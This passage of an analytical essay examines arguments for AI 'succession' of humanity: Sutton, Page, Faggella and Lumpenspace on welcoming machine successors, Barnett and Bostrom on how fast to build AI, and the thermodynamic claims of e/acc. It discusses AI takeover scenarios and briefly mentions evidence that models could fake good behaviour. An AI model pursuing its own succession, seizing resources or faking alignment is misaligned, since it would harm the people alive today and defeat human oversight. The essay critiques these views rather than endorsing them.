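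Moravec also described how a person might join these mind children. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient switches back and forth between the program and the original to compare them and, once satisfied, lets the surgeon remove that layer. The surgeon repeats this, layer by layer, until a computer is doing all of the patient's thinking. Moravec held that the person survives, because a person is a pattern and the process that carries it on. If people can move into machines, succession could take place without anyone dying, but otherwise humans would be gone and only their machine descendants would remain.

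In the 1990s, Nick Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He also said, as quoted in Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*, that he wanted to liberate the means of production and had no interest in "liberation of the human species". He doesn't present machines as humanity's children, and in his account they owe humans nothing. The word "accelerationism" also has a separate, violent following. According to Mind Matters (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê distinguishes Land's thesis about AI from a doctrine of the same name that centres on a racist apocalypse. Verdon and Bayeslord borrowed Land's view of capitalism but not his indifference to human liberation, since Verdon justifies growth partly by the future humans it would support.

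Google co-founder Larry Page reached a similar view well before e/acc existed, though the evidence is second-hand. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party. Page said that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this. When Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, Page called him "specieist" for treating some beings as inferior because they ran on silicon.

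The accusation of speciesism gets its force from the debate over animals, where philosophers such as Peter Singer argue that a being's suffering counts equally whatever its species. But Singer's principle applies only to beings that can suffer or enjoy things, so favouring humans over a machine that feels nothing is no more prejudiced than favouring dogs over cars. If the machine does feel, the principle protects both the machine and humans, and so doesn't justify replacing either against their will.

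Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which AI learns from rewards), has made the most sustained case among working AI researchers. In "AI Succession", a talk for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, he said that people should prepare for succession without fearing it, and quoted Moravec's advice to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that systems that humans keep in an inferior position might assert themselves as our successors anyway. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of another talk, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

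Sutton restated the argument in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity or could enforce a common view of how the world should go, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to augmented humans, is inevitable, and he encouraged people to be proud of it as the universe's passage from things that replicate to things that are designed. He allowed that this pride was partly a matter of choice, since people can see the same machines as offspring or as strangers.

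The four steps are a forecast, which can't show that the result is desirable. They also give no reason to hurry. If succession is coming whatever anyone does, a few years of delay would not prevent it, though they might affect what kind of AI takes over. Sutton isn't part of e/acc and doesn't argue from free energy, but he shares Verdon's political views on AI. He wants decentralised cooperation and warns against central control "based on fear/safety".

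### Approval with conditions

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and advisory firm, accepts that humans may hand over the future but asks to whom. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Above all, he thinks the successor must be conscious and must keep developing new capacities and forms of value, as life has done. He compares life to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now.

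Faggella's position has consequences that most accelerationists would dislike. Competing companies have no particular reason to build in the traits he requires, and he has argued for international governance of advanced AI so that a race doesn't decide which kind of machine gets built. In terms of the algebra above, he thinks s might be close to 1 for the right machine and close to 0 for the wrong one. A successionist would then have successionist reasons to value a slowdown that gave researchers time to tell the two apart.

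In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, recorded in 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira debated a writer known as Lumpenspace, who sets almost no conditions on AI succeeding humanity. Lumpenspace put the chance that biological humans will be gone within about two generations at perhaps 30 percent, and was content with that. He said that humans would be "superseded" rather than eliminated, and that monkeys share few of the things he values about humanity. He declined to be on "Team Beff Jezos" because he cares about intelligence and evolution and not much about thermodynamics.

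Lumpenspace rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He sees interest in becoming more intelligent increase from ants to mice to cats to people, and he argues that an agent that pursued understanding would beat any agent with other priorities. He doesn't expect a superintelligence to fill the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, because it would find that boring. Its values might look horrible to us, but a modern city would have terrified an Australopithecus, and Lumpenspace is glad that our ancestors had no way to bind us to their values.

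Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and would accept digital descendants, so he and Lumpenspace disagree over how strange those descendants can be. He thinks that people who say "they're our descendants" tend to end up endorsing whatever conquers everything, even if it spreads like a cancer. He guesses that if all the humans who have ever lived could see our whole way of life, at least 20 percent would dislike parts of it but approve overall, and he wants a successor that could pass a similar test. Lumpenspace replied that most would be horrified, and that the gap between us and a superintelligence will be far wider than the gap between us and our ancestors.

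Lumpenspace's argument from competition has a gap. An agent with any goal, even making paperclips, has reason to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with almost everything. So competition may well favour agents that seek intelligence, but they could seek it as a tool for worthless goals. Many clever people, for example, use their talents to sell cigarettes.

### Would anyone be there?

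The founders of e/acc would not welcome just any successor. Verdon and a colleague call the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome", in a passage quoted in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, and they grant that technology makes it easier to bring about. They aim to minimise the risk to "life itself, as a whole". It therefore matters greatly to them whether AI successors would be conscious, but their only assurance on this point is one sentence in the 2022 list, which predicts that "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution.

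In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experiences. Evolution cannot select against such zombies, because selection acts on behavior and theirs is the same. The sentence must therefore mean that unconscious systems would be less capable. Verdon and Bayeslord have a reason to think so, because they suppose that consciousness appears once a mind passes a certain scale, as a "simple phase transition". If so, highly intelligent zombies can't exist, and evolution has none to eliminate. But they offer no evidence for this supposition, and no argument that experience would help a system compete if it could become very intelligent without it.

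If substrate independence is true, a machine with the right organisation could be conscious, but the machines that win a commercial or military competition might be organised differently. An AI might do everything that consciousness does for animals by another route, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Some scientists also reject substrate independence itself. According to integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing. If Tononi is right, Moravec's patient would gradually stop being conscious during the operation while still saying they felt fine.

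Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work underlies much of the concern about AI, described how competition could remove consciousness from a thriving economy. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) he imagined minds that buy standard modules to take over more and more of their functions, because the modules do each task better and more cheaply. The minds that outsource more get more done and so multiply, until the economy consists of efficient modules working for one another and no conscious beings remain. Every step is an improvement if measured by growth. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he called the result "a Disneyland without children", a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit.

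Bostrom didn't claim that this will happen, and his story assumes that the modules can be unconscious without performing worse. So he and the founders face the same unanswered question about what consciousness is for. But the two errors would not do equal harm. If the founders are wrong, the worst outcome by their own standard would happen while every indicator they watch is rising. A galaxy full of unconscious beings would still be a Type III civilisation, and Verdon's formula for total intelligence would not score it any lower.

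Markets would also have trouble telling conscious AI from unconscious AI. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Customers who get the same work at the same price have no reason to prefer an AI that feels something. Verdon's usual answer to AI safety problems, that buyers will select for what they want, therefore doesn't help here. Bostrom thought only global coordination could keep competition from leading to a future without consciousness, and that is the remedy Verdon fears most.

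Consciousness alone wouldn't make succession good, because conscious successors could be miserable. Bostrom's 2004 essay has a second scenario in which the winners are conscious but spend their lives on drudgery, since play and friendship no longer help anyone compete. Pain may be an effective way to make workers work. Verdon's preferred measure, persistence, would not account for this suffering, since a civilisation can suffer greatly and still persist for a very long time.

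A successionist can fairly answer that humans set a low standard. We have fought world wars and we confine billions of animals in factory farms, and nobody has shown that AI would be worse. A utilitarian, who counts well-being wherever it occurs, should find this uncomfortable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* argues that effective altruists who count the welfare of shrimp have already given up human-centredness and can't consistently insist on preserving humanity for ever. The argument succeeds against anyone whose only objection to succession is that the successors aren't human, but not against someone who doubts that the successors would feel anything.

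### The charge of favouring extinction

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that if we take general AI seriously, the aim of e/acc is "to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". In *Truthdig*, the philosopher Émile Torres extends the charge to the movement's opponents. Many people who warn about AI are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority today. Torres finds their vision nearly identical to that of e/acc, because both groups want a vast population spread across galaxies at the top of the Kardashev scale and expect most of it to be digital.

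Torres supports this with the longtermists' own words. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander its legacy. Bostrom writes that if machines without consciousness replaced biological intelligence, that could be an existential catastrophe (an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential). Torres takes Bostrom to object only to the lack of consciousness, not to the replacement. Torres also disputes the claim that e/acc differs from transhumanism by having no allegiance to biology, because most transhumanists have none either. In later writing Torres calls such views "pro-extinctionist", and distinguishes the extinction of our species with successors from its extinction without any.

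Successionists have several answers to the charge that they welcome human extinction. Moravec and Sutton say that a lineage that passes to its children hasn't died out, and Lumpenspace similarly distinguishes being superseded from being eliminated. Verdon can reply that he predicts coexistence and wants more humans, and the e/acc programme does call for population growth. Several also say that the change is coming regardless, so their critics are mistaking a forecast for a wish.

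The family comparison is the most appealing of these answers, but children don't normally kill their parents, and most parents choose to have them. A slow succession might fit the comparison if people moved into machines or had fewer children by choice while AI took on more of the world's work. A superintelligence that seized the planet's resources within a few years would not, whatever it later achieved. The eight billion people alive have claims that don't depend on who comes after them, and nobody has asked their permission. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI leads to deaths would also count against an AI that killed people.

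Verdon also weakens his defence by tying approval to growth. In his debate with Connor Leahy, an AI-safety advocate, he spoke of the entities "most inclined towards growth". *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* replies that the word for such an entity is "cancer", which tends to kill its host. Verdon's prediction that humans will share the future may be sincere and right, but if it failed, a follower would find no reason to object in the 2022 list, provided that the machines were conscious and kept growing.

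The charge is fair against Land, who expected nothing human to survive and had no interest in liberating the species, and against anyone who would accept whatever AI wins. It is unfair to Faggella, who would not approve of most possible successors, and to the many e/acc supporters who want what Andreessen wants. Torres takes little comfort in these differences. In *Truthdig*, Torres describes the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists as a family dispute between two groups that share a cosmic ambition, and hopes that neither gets to decide what the future looks like.

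## The case for deciding without the cosmic future

Torres and Matthew Barnett both want to leave the cosmic future out of AI policy, although Barnett is an accelerationist. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and he argues for speed on behalf of people alive now. The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, rejects most of what Barnett hopes for and thinks that promises of a cosmic future mainly serve the billionaires who make them.

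### Barnett's argument for speed

People give little weight to the very distant future in most decisions. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, observes that almost nobody would accept a ruinous war because of a calculation that it would pay off over the next billion years. Even in housing policy, where researchers have plenty of data, experts disagree about what a measure will do in 20 or 30 years. Barnett infers that we shouldn't impose large harms on living people for benefits that nobody can predict. He counts a delay to AI as such a harm because it postpones medical advances and higher incomes.

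Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception, since its effect on the distant future is easy to predict. Barnett agrees when the cause is an asteroid, which would leave nobody to settle space. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread through the universe. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but civilisation would still have a long future, so he thinks Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety far ahead of speed doesn't apply.

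Without the cosmic future, the choice depends on comparing the lives AI might end with the lives it might lengthen. Barnett thinks people who fear AI should also expect great benefits from it, because a system clever enough to exterminate us with nanotechnology could "just as easily" cure ageing. A commenter called Aaron objected that curing ageing is a narrow goal, while killing people is a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale.

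Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade. His figure is high, since about 62 million people die each year, or 620 million in a decade, and AI would not have saved them all. His conclusion still holds, because cutting extinction risk by one point is equivalent to preventing only 80 million expected deaths. By the same count, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay of that length would easily be worthwhile.

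Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he sees language models improving in the same way. The analogy works for faults that a society can survive, but not for a first accident that kills everyone. The commenter titotal also pointed out that if we make technology safe by adapting to it, very rapid change leaves less time to adapt, and asked Barnett how fast he thought AI should advance.

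### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines a similar trade-off, considering only the interests of existing people. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, although some die before the launch. The best delay is usually less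 than ten years and often zero. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a capable system to study, so his fuller models often favour developing one quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The short delays depend heavily on one simplification. To get 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Across eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the harm of waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best delay is about eight months. With the actual death rate, which is below 1 percent a year,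 the same reasoning gives a delay of about ten years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people want to maximise life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most of them to find the question absurd. He wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is angry that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out of the calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the restriction to existing people as his overall view, but thought it might be one component of a better one.

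Bostrom draws no policy recommendation from his models, partly because a real pause could go wrong in ways the models leave out, such as pushing research into military or secret programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, since it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause. He worries much more about a worldwide prohibition, and on this his view is close to Verdon's.

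### Can Barnett trust his own forecasts?

Barnett's argument requires that the far future can be left out of the calculation, and several people who replied to him argued that it can't. David Denkenberger wrote that replacement by AI would be a small matter in the long run only if the AI future had almost exactly the same value as the human one. Barnett answered that this assumes humans would otherwise stay in control for billions of years. He thinks preventing a takeover now would more likely just postpone the loss of control for a time that is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that the stakes remain astronomical even if humans are 99.9999999 percent certain to lose control eventually.

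Denkenberger's arithmetic is right. Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point, an AI future would be half as good as a human one, and human control, once saved, has a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting. Barnett cites an estimate of 10²³ future lives as the longtermists' minimum. The expected gain is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ × 10²³, or 500 billion lives, over sixty times the present population. Making the chance a bit smaller would still leave a large expected gain, so Barnett has to deny that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes should guide policy at all. Many people do deny this, with good reason, since the same arithmetic would justify almost any sacrifice. But that is a view about how to make decisions, and studying AI won't show whether it is correct.

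His replacement scenario is also a long-range forecast. Toby Tremlett noted that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, and there would be no AI civilisation. Dylan Richardson doubted that AI minds would resemble ours closely enough to want one.

Charlie Guthmann thought Barnett was inconsistent to claim ignorance about the harms while assuming the benefits. New medicines take a long time to reach patients even when the science is ready. In 2006 researchers linked Crohn's disease to the gene for the receptor of the protein IL-23, but Skyrizi, one of the main drugs that target IL-23, was not approved for Crohn's until 2022. Guthmann estimated that approval takes at least about seven years, so if sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, he would not expect it to significantly change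 the drugs we use until the early 2040s.

Barnett gave Guthmann's point some support in a reply to Guy Raveh, who had suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, while slowing down language models. Barnett thought this would achieve much less than general-purpose AI agents would, because medical progress depends on the whole economy. He wrote that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, since the scanners also needed a helium-liquefying industry. That is a fair answer to Raveh, but it means that the benefits Barnett expects depend on agents rebuilding many industries, which is harder to forecast than a new drug.

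If cures arrive 15 years after the AI that discovers them, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year. A long wait for new medicines therefore doesn't by itself make the harm from delay small. Delay does less harm if something other than AI sets the pace, such as clinical trials or the construction of factories, because starting the AI late might then not delay the cures at all.

Barnett's housing example was meant to show how little experts know about the next 20 or 30 years, which is when he expects AI's benefits to arrive. He can still reasonably claim to know more about 2045 than about the year one billion. But Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with him, suggested that the amount of change to come limits prediction, so that if the world economy grew ten times faster, we could predict only a tenth as far ahead. If he is right, Barnett's problem is worse, because the faster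 AI transforms the world, the harder it is to predict whom it will help.

The forecast that AI might kill eight billion people is also about the next few decades. Barnett's scepticism about the distant future therefore doesn't remove the main argument for caution, and he doesn't claim that it does. His support for speed depends on his low estimate of the danger. He sees no evidence that current models are faking their good behaviour, whereas Häggström cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that models are beginning to acquire the situational awareness they would need to fake it. Someone who shared all Barnett's doubts about the far future but thought two years of safety work would cut the risk by five percentage points should still want those two years.

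### Becker's objections to settling space

Becker makes two kinds of objection in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, some about what is physically possible and others about what is right. Either kind could succeed without the other.

Becker argues in *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars* that Mars has too little gravity, too much radiation, no air and poisonous soil. Elon Musk wants a million people there by 2050 so that humanity can survive a disaster on Earth, but Earth would be the better place to live even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Mammals survived that impact, but none could survive unprotected on Mars today. In a podcast interview with Duran, *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, Becker added that asteroids hit Mars more often than Earth. Musk has proposed melting the planet's ice caps with nuclear weapons to thicken its atmosphere, but the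 caps hold far too little frozen gas. Becker also thinks that the giant space stations Jeff Bezos favours are unworkable and that the stars are too far away to reach.

He also argues that exponential growth always ends. Kardashev's projection that humanity would reach Type III in about 5,800 years illustrates the point. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light could not reach most of its stars in that time.

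Becker is convincing about Musk's timetable. His objections are much weaker against Verdon and Bayeslord, who expect minds to travel on non-biological hardware. Machines can survive radiation and thin air, and rovers have worked on Mars for years. A civilisation could also approach Type II by building solar collectors around the Sun without anybody living near them. Becker would answer that machines intelligent enough to do all this are science fiction too. That claim is much less convincing now, because AI has advanced much faster since 2025 than he thought plausible.

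Becker's moral objections are about power and neglect. A Mars colony would depend on Musk's company SpaceX for supplies, and Becker says every such plan leaves a few billionaires in control of everyone else. He says that Musk has used the need to reach Mars as an excuse for ignoring worker safety, and that Bezos thinks spending his fortune on space is more important than spending it on problems on Earth. He also reports that Sam Altman isn't worried about how much electricity data centres use because Altman expects AI to solve global warming.

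In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) calls the book a hostile pamphlet and objects most to its attack on the study of existential risk. He argues that people can disagree about whether to settle space, but that no future of any kind is possible unless humanity first survives.

### The shared-ideology thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR research institute, and Émile Torres trace the ambition to build general AI to a single family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap in membership, and most of their followers hope that technology will transform humanity or carry it into space. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the family descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Jaiswal (2025),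 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their account of two waves, an older eugenics that controlled who had children and a newer one that relies on enhancement technologies. Gebru and Torres think that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement to build general AI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They say that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols, much as Raveh suggested.

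If they are right about the history, it explains why rich people find the cosmic vision attractive and is a reason to check the claims behind it carefully, but it doesn't show whether those claims are false. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative about Silicon Valley, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. The label is certainly a poor guide to views on slowing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, while Verdon wants almost no restrictions. Bostrom, whose work helped found longtermism, has now written the most careful argument for haste, which doesn't appeal to the far future.

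Recent critics worry more about how cosmic promises benefit the people who make them. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, extends this criticism to warnings of doom. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power" that turns questions about workers and accountability into puzzles about hypothetical minds and presents the heads of AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians. His evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models, while the law did little for warehouse workers whose movements algorithms already dictate.

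Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that SpaceX went public in June partly on the claim that general AI is near, and that by September 2026 it was worth more than 2 trillion dollars. She sees a "cult" whose aim is to make most people superfluous. The word "cult" makes her argument easy to dismiss, but she is right that a few people's beliefs about the future now direct very large sums. It is harder to show that these beliefs cause the neglect of workers and the poor. Companies ignored worker safety long before anyone planned to colonise the galaxy, and a billionaire who gave up on Mars might not spend the money on the poor.

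Verdon shares the fear of a few companies controlling AI, but he expects regulation to make the problem worse, while O'Sullivan complains that the companies already face too little regulation. They disagree about how power becomes concentrated, and that disagreement doesn't depend on whether humanity expands into space.

### Who gains from growth

Accelerationists deny that they neglect the present. Andreessen's claim that delay will lead to deaths is about people alive now, and Barnett points out that innovation has lifted billions out of poverty. Bostrom challenges critics who speak for the disadvantaged by arguing that people who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose from a risky launch and the least time to wait for a safer one. By his calculation, a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favor an earlier launch.

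His calculation assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. Maréchal gives a reason to doubt this: Musk, who predicts that AI will soon be smarter than all of humanity combined, also helped destroy American aid programmes that kept people alive. Those programmes used treatments that already existed. Guthmann observes that much of what would improve health is already common knowledge, but incentives and politics stand in the way. So growth could do enormous good for the worst off, but, as Becker argues, how much of it reaches them depends on who controls the technology.

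### Is the goal wrong or only distant?

At most, Becker's physical objections show that people can't settle space, or can't for a very long time, not that settling it would be bad. His moral objections are mainly to the people in charge and to what they neglect in the meantime. Those objections wouldn't apply to a democratic world that had ended poverty before it sent out ships.

Some critics go further and say that the goal itself is a mistake. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space is a danger to humanity, partly because anyone who can divert asteroids can also aim them. A reply in The Space Review argued that Deudney never compared a future with settlements to one without them, and that a civilisation spread over several worlds could survive many more kinds of disaster. Independent settlements do help against an asteroid, but they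 help less against a war between worlds or a hostile AI that can travel as easily as humans can.

Becker himself challenges the belief that a civilisation must expand or decay. Bezos has warned that staying on Earth would mean "population control combined with energy rationing". A physicist who reviewed Becker's book in *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)* replied that space settlers would depend on careful recycling more than anyone, so humanity needs to learn sustainability wherever it lives. Energy use on Earth also has room to grow. Humanity uses power equal to about one ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so a hundredfold increase would still take only 1 percent. These are good reasons to doubt that we have a duty to expand soon, but they don't justify forbidding expansion to people who want it.

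Distance still counts against the accelerationists, though not in the way Becker supposes. If the nearest stars are thousands of years of travel away, starting a year late adds very little to the time it takes to reach them. Someone who values settling the galaxy above everything else could accept this and still oppose a slowdown, but only for fear that the delay would become permanent.

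## Does physics favour faster growth, and would that make it right?

Andreessen and Barnett defend speed by pointing to what AI might do for people. Verdon and Bayeslord also claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. They base this on published physics, chiefly a formula by Gavin Crooks and Jeremy England's work building on it. Most of that physics is sound, but its scope is much narrower than the future of civilisation. Even if some law did push matter towards growth, people could still ask whether they ought to pursue it.

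### The odds against running backwards

A billiard ball that rolls to a stop gives its energy of motion to the table as heat. The laws that govern atoms also allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth all happen to push the same way and set the ball rolling, but nobody has ever seen this. In 1999 Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, tied the odds of such reversals to the entropy that a process creates. For a system surrounded by something at a steady temperature T, such as a dish in a warm bath, the relation is:

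chance of a process / chance of its exact reverse = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the process releases into the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random jostling. A process that releases 1 kT of heat is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 10 kT is 22,000 times as likely. A billiard ball moving at a metre per second releases about 2 × 10¹⁹ kT as it stops. The odds against it spontaneously starting to move again are a number with about nine billion billion digits.

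Reversals do happen in single molecules, where the heat is only a few kT, so experimenters can test the relation there. *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment that confirmed it by folding and unfolding a single RNA hairpin with optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects in laser light.

Crooks's formula compares a process with the same process run backwards. It explains why a ball rolling on a table stops and doesn't start again, but not whether the ball was more likely to stop at the left end or the right. Similarly, when matter absorbs energy and gives it off as heat, a path that releases a lot of heat is more likely than its reversal, but it may be no more likely than a different path.

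### What it costs to make a copy

Bacteria often divide, but two bacteria never turn back into one bacterium and the food the other grew from. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) uses this irreversibility to calculate the minimum heat a living thing must release when it copies itself.

Crooks's formula describes one exact path for every atom. England averaged over all the paths that lead from "one bacterium" to "two bacteria", and showed that the total entropy they produce must be at least the natural logarithm of the forward chance divided by the reverse chance. In a short time dt, each replicator makes a copy with probability g dt, and a new copy falls back into its ingredients with probability δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves:

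heat released / kT + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(g / δ)

Internal entropy measures how many ways the material can be arranged. Building an organism out of scattered food usually lowers this entropy, so the organism has to release more heat to compensate.

England applied the formula to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. It contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, and each takes around 600 years to break by itself in water. England reasoned that a cell is even less likely to turn back into food than to have all its peptide bonds break at once. From this he calculated that each division must release at least 42 kT of heat per bond. *E. coli* actually releases 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum.

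England's formula gives accelerationists some support. He rearranged it to show that, for a given durability and internal entropy, a replicator that releases more heat can have a higher maximum growth rate. He concluded that an organism's greatest possible fitness depends on how well it exploits the energy around it. But the formula only sets an upper limit on growth and doesn't imply that organisms will evolve towards it. MIT News reported his view that *E. coli* is unlikely to evolve to its fastest possible growth, because it has to do more than copy itself.

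The formula doesn't set a speed either, because it limits only the ratio of g to δ. Suppose replicator A makes one copy an hour and falls apart at a rate of 0.01 an hour, while B makes 100 copies an hour and falls apart at a rate of 1 an hour. Both have a ratio of 100 and must dissipate at least 4.6 kT per copy, but B's population grows a hundred times as fast. England pointed out that falling apart faster can therefore be an advantage. He calculated that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years needs at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that drives it releases about 10. DNA lasts tens of millions of years, so copying it at the same speed would need at least 16, more than the same reaction can supply.

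Later physicists have disagreed about how generally the result applies. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's starting relation in a different way and thought it rested on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general method but argues that the formula for replicators can't be a universal law. England defined decay as a return to the original ingredients. A replicator that speeds up the assembly of copies must also speed up the exact reverse process, so each replicator reverts more often as the population grows, and the decay rate δ can't be constant.

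Real bacteria die and leave debris, which is a separate process from growth run backwards. About five in every 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. When Kolchinsky put that rate into England's formula, the minimum energy needed to make a new bacterium came to 7.6 kT, less than half of what a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The actual figure is about 330 billion kT. A minimum so far below what bacteria use can't explain how they grow, let alone how economies do.

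### Comparing two futures

Verdon and Bayeslord's claim is about rival futures, and England did take up that question. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles that an outside force keeps shaking, and asked which of two later arrangements, A or B, is more likely. They derived a formula that amounts to this:

ln(chance of A / chance of B) = difference in disorder + difference in ease of return + difference in average heat − difference in the unevenness of the heat

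The disorder term favours arrangements that can come about in many ways. Ease of return is the chance of going back to the start by the same routes, and a high chance favours an arrangement because a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions. Accelerationists have in mind the average heat term, which favours an arrangement if matter absorbs and releases more energy on the way to it. The last term counts against arrangements whose heat varies a lot from one route to another.

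"Exponentially" is a fair description of the effect of heat alone. If A releases 10 kT more heat than B, A is about 22,000 times as likely when everything else is equal, but it seldom is. For example, a particle might sit in a valley with equally high passes to its left and right. The valley on the left is 10 kT deeper than the one on the right, so crossing to the left releases 10 kT more heat. That extra heat multiplies the odds of going left by 22,000, but climbing back out of the deeper valley is 22,000 times less likely, which cancels the gain. The particle's first jump is equally likely to go either way, because its direction depends only on the height of the passes.

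Perunov and colleagues built an example in which heat did accompany a preference for one valley, though they call it a contrivance. A driving force raised and lowered that valley and its pass together, so that returning was equally hard from either side. If the passes are 10 kT high, a particle is up to 148 times as likely to jump to the driven side at the best moment of the cycle, and 27 times as likely on average.

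They also say that the most likely outcome won't generally be the one that releases the most heat. Much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycles that return the system to where it began. A computer that repeats a pointless calculation all day turns its electricity into heat as completely as one that discovers a drug. Verdon's own company is trying to get more computing out of each watt, which would release less heat for the same result.

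Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is hard to use. Comparing two outcomes with the original version requires knowing the chances of reversal, which takes so much detailed knowledge that one "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". The averages also depend mostly on events too rare for anyone to observe. They avoided the second problem by counting only the likely paths, but the first remains. A physicist might still manage the calculation for a handful of shaken particles, but nobody can estimate any of the four terms for a world that regulates AI and a world that doesn't.

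### What driven matter does

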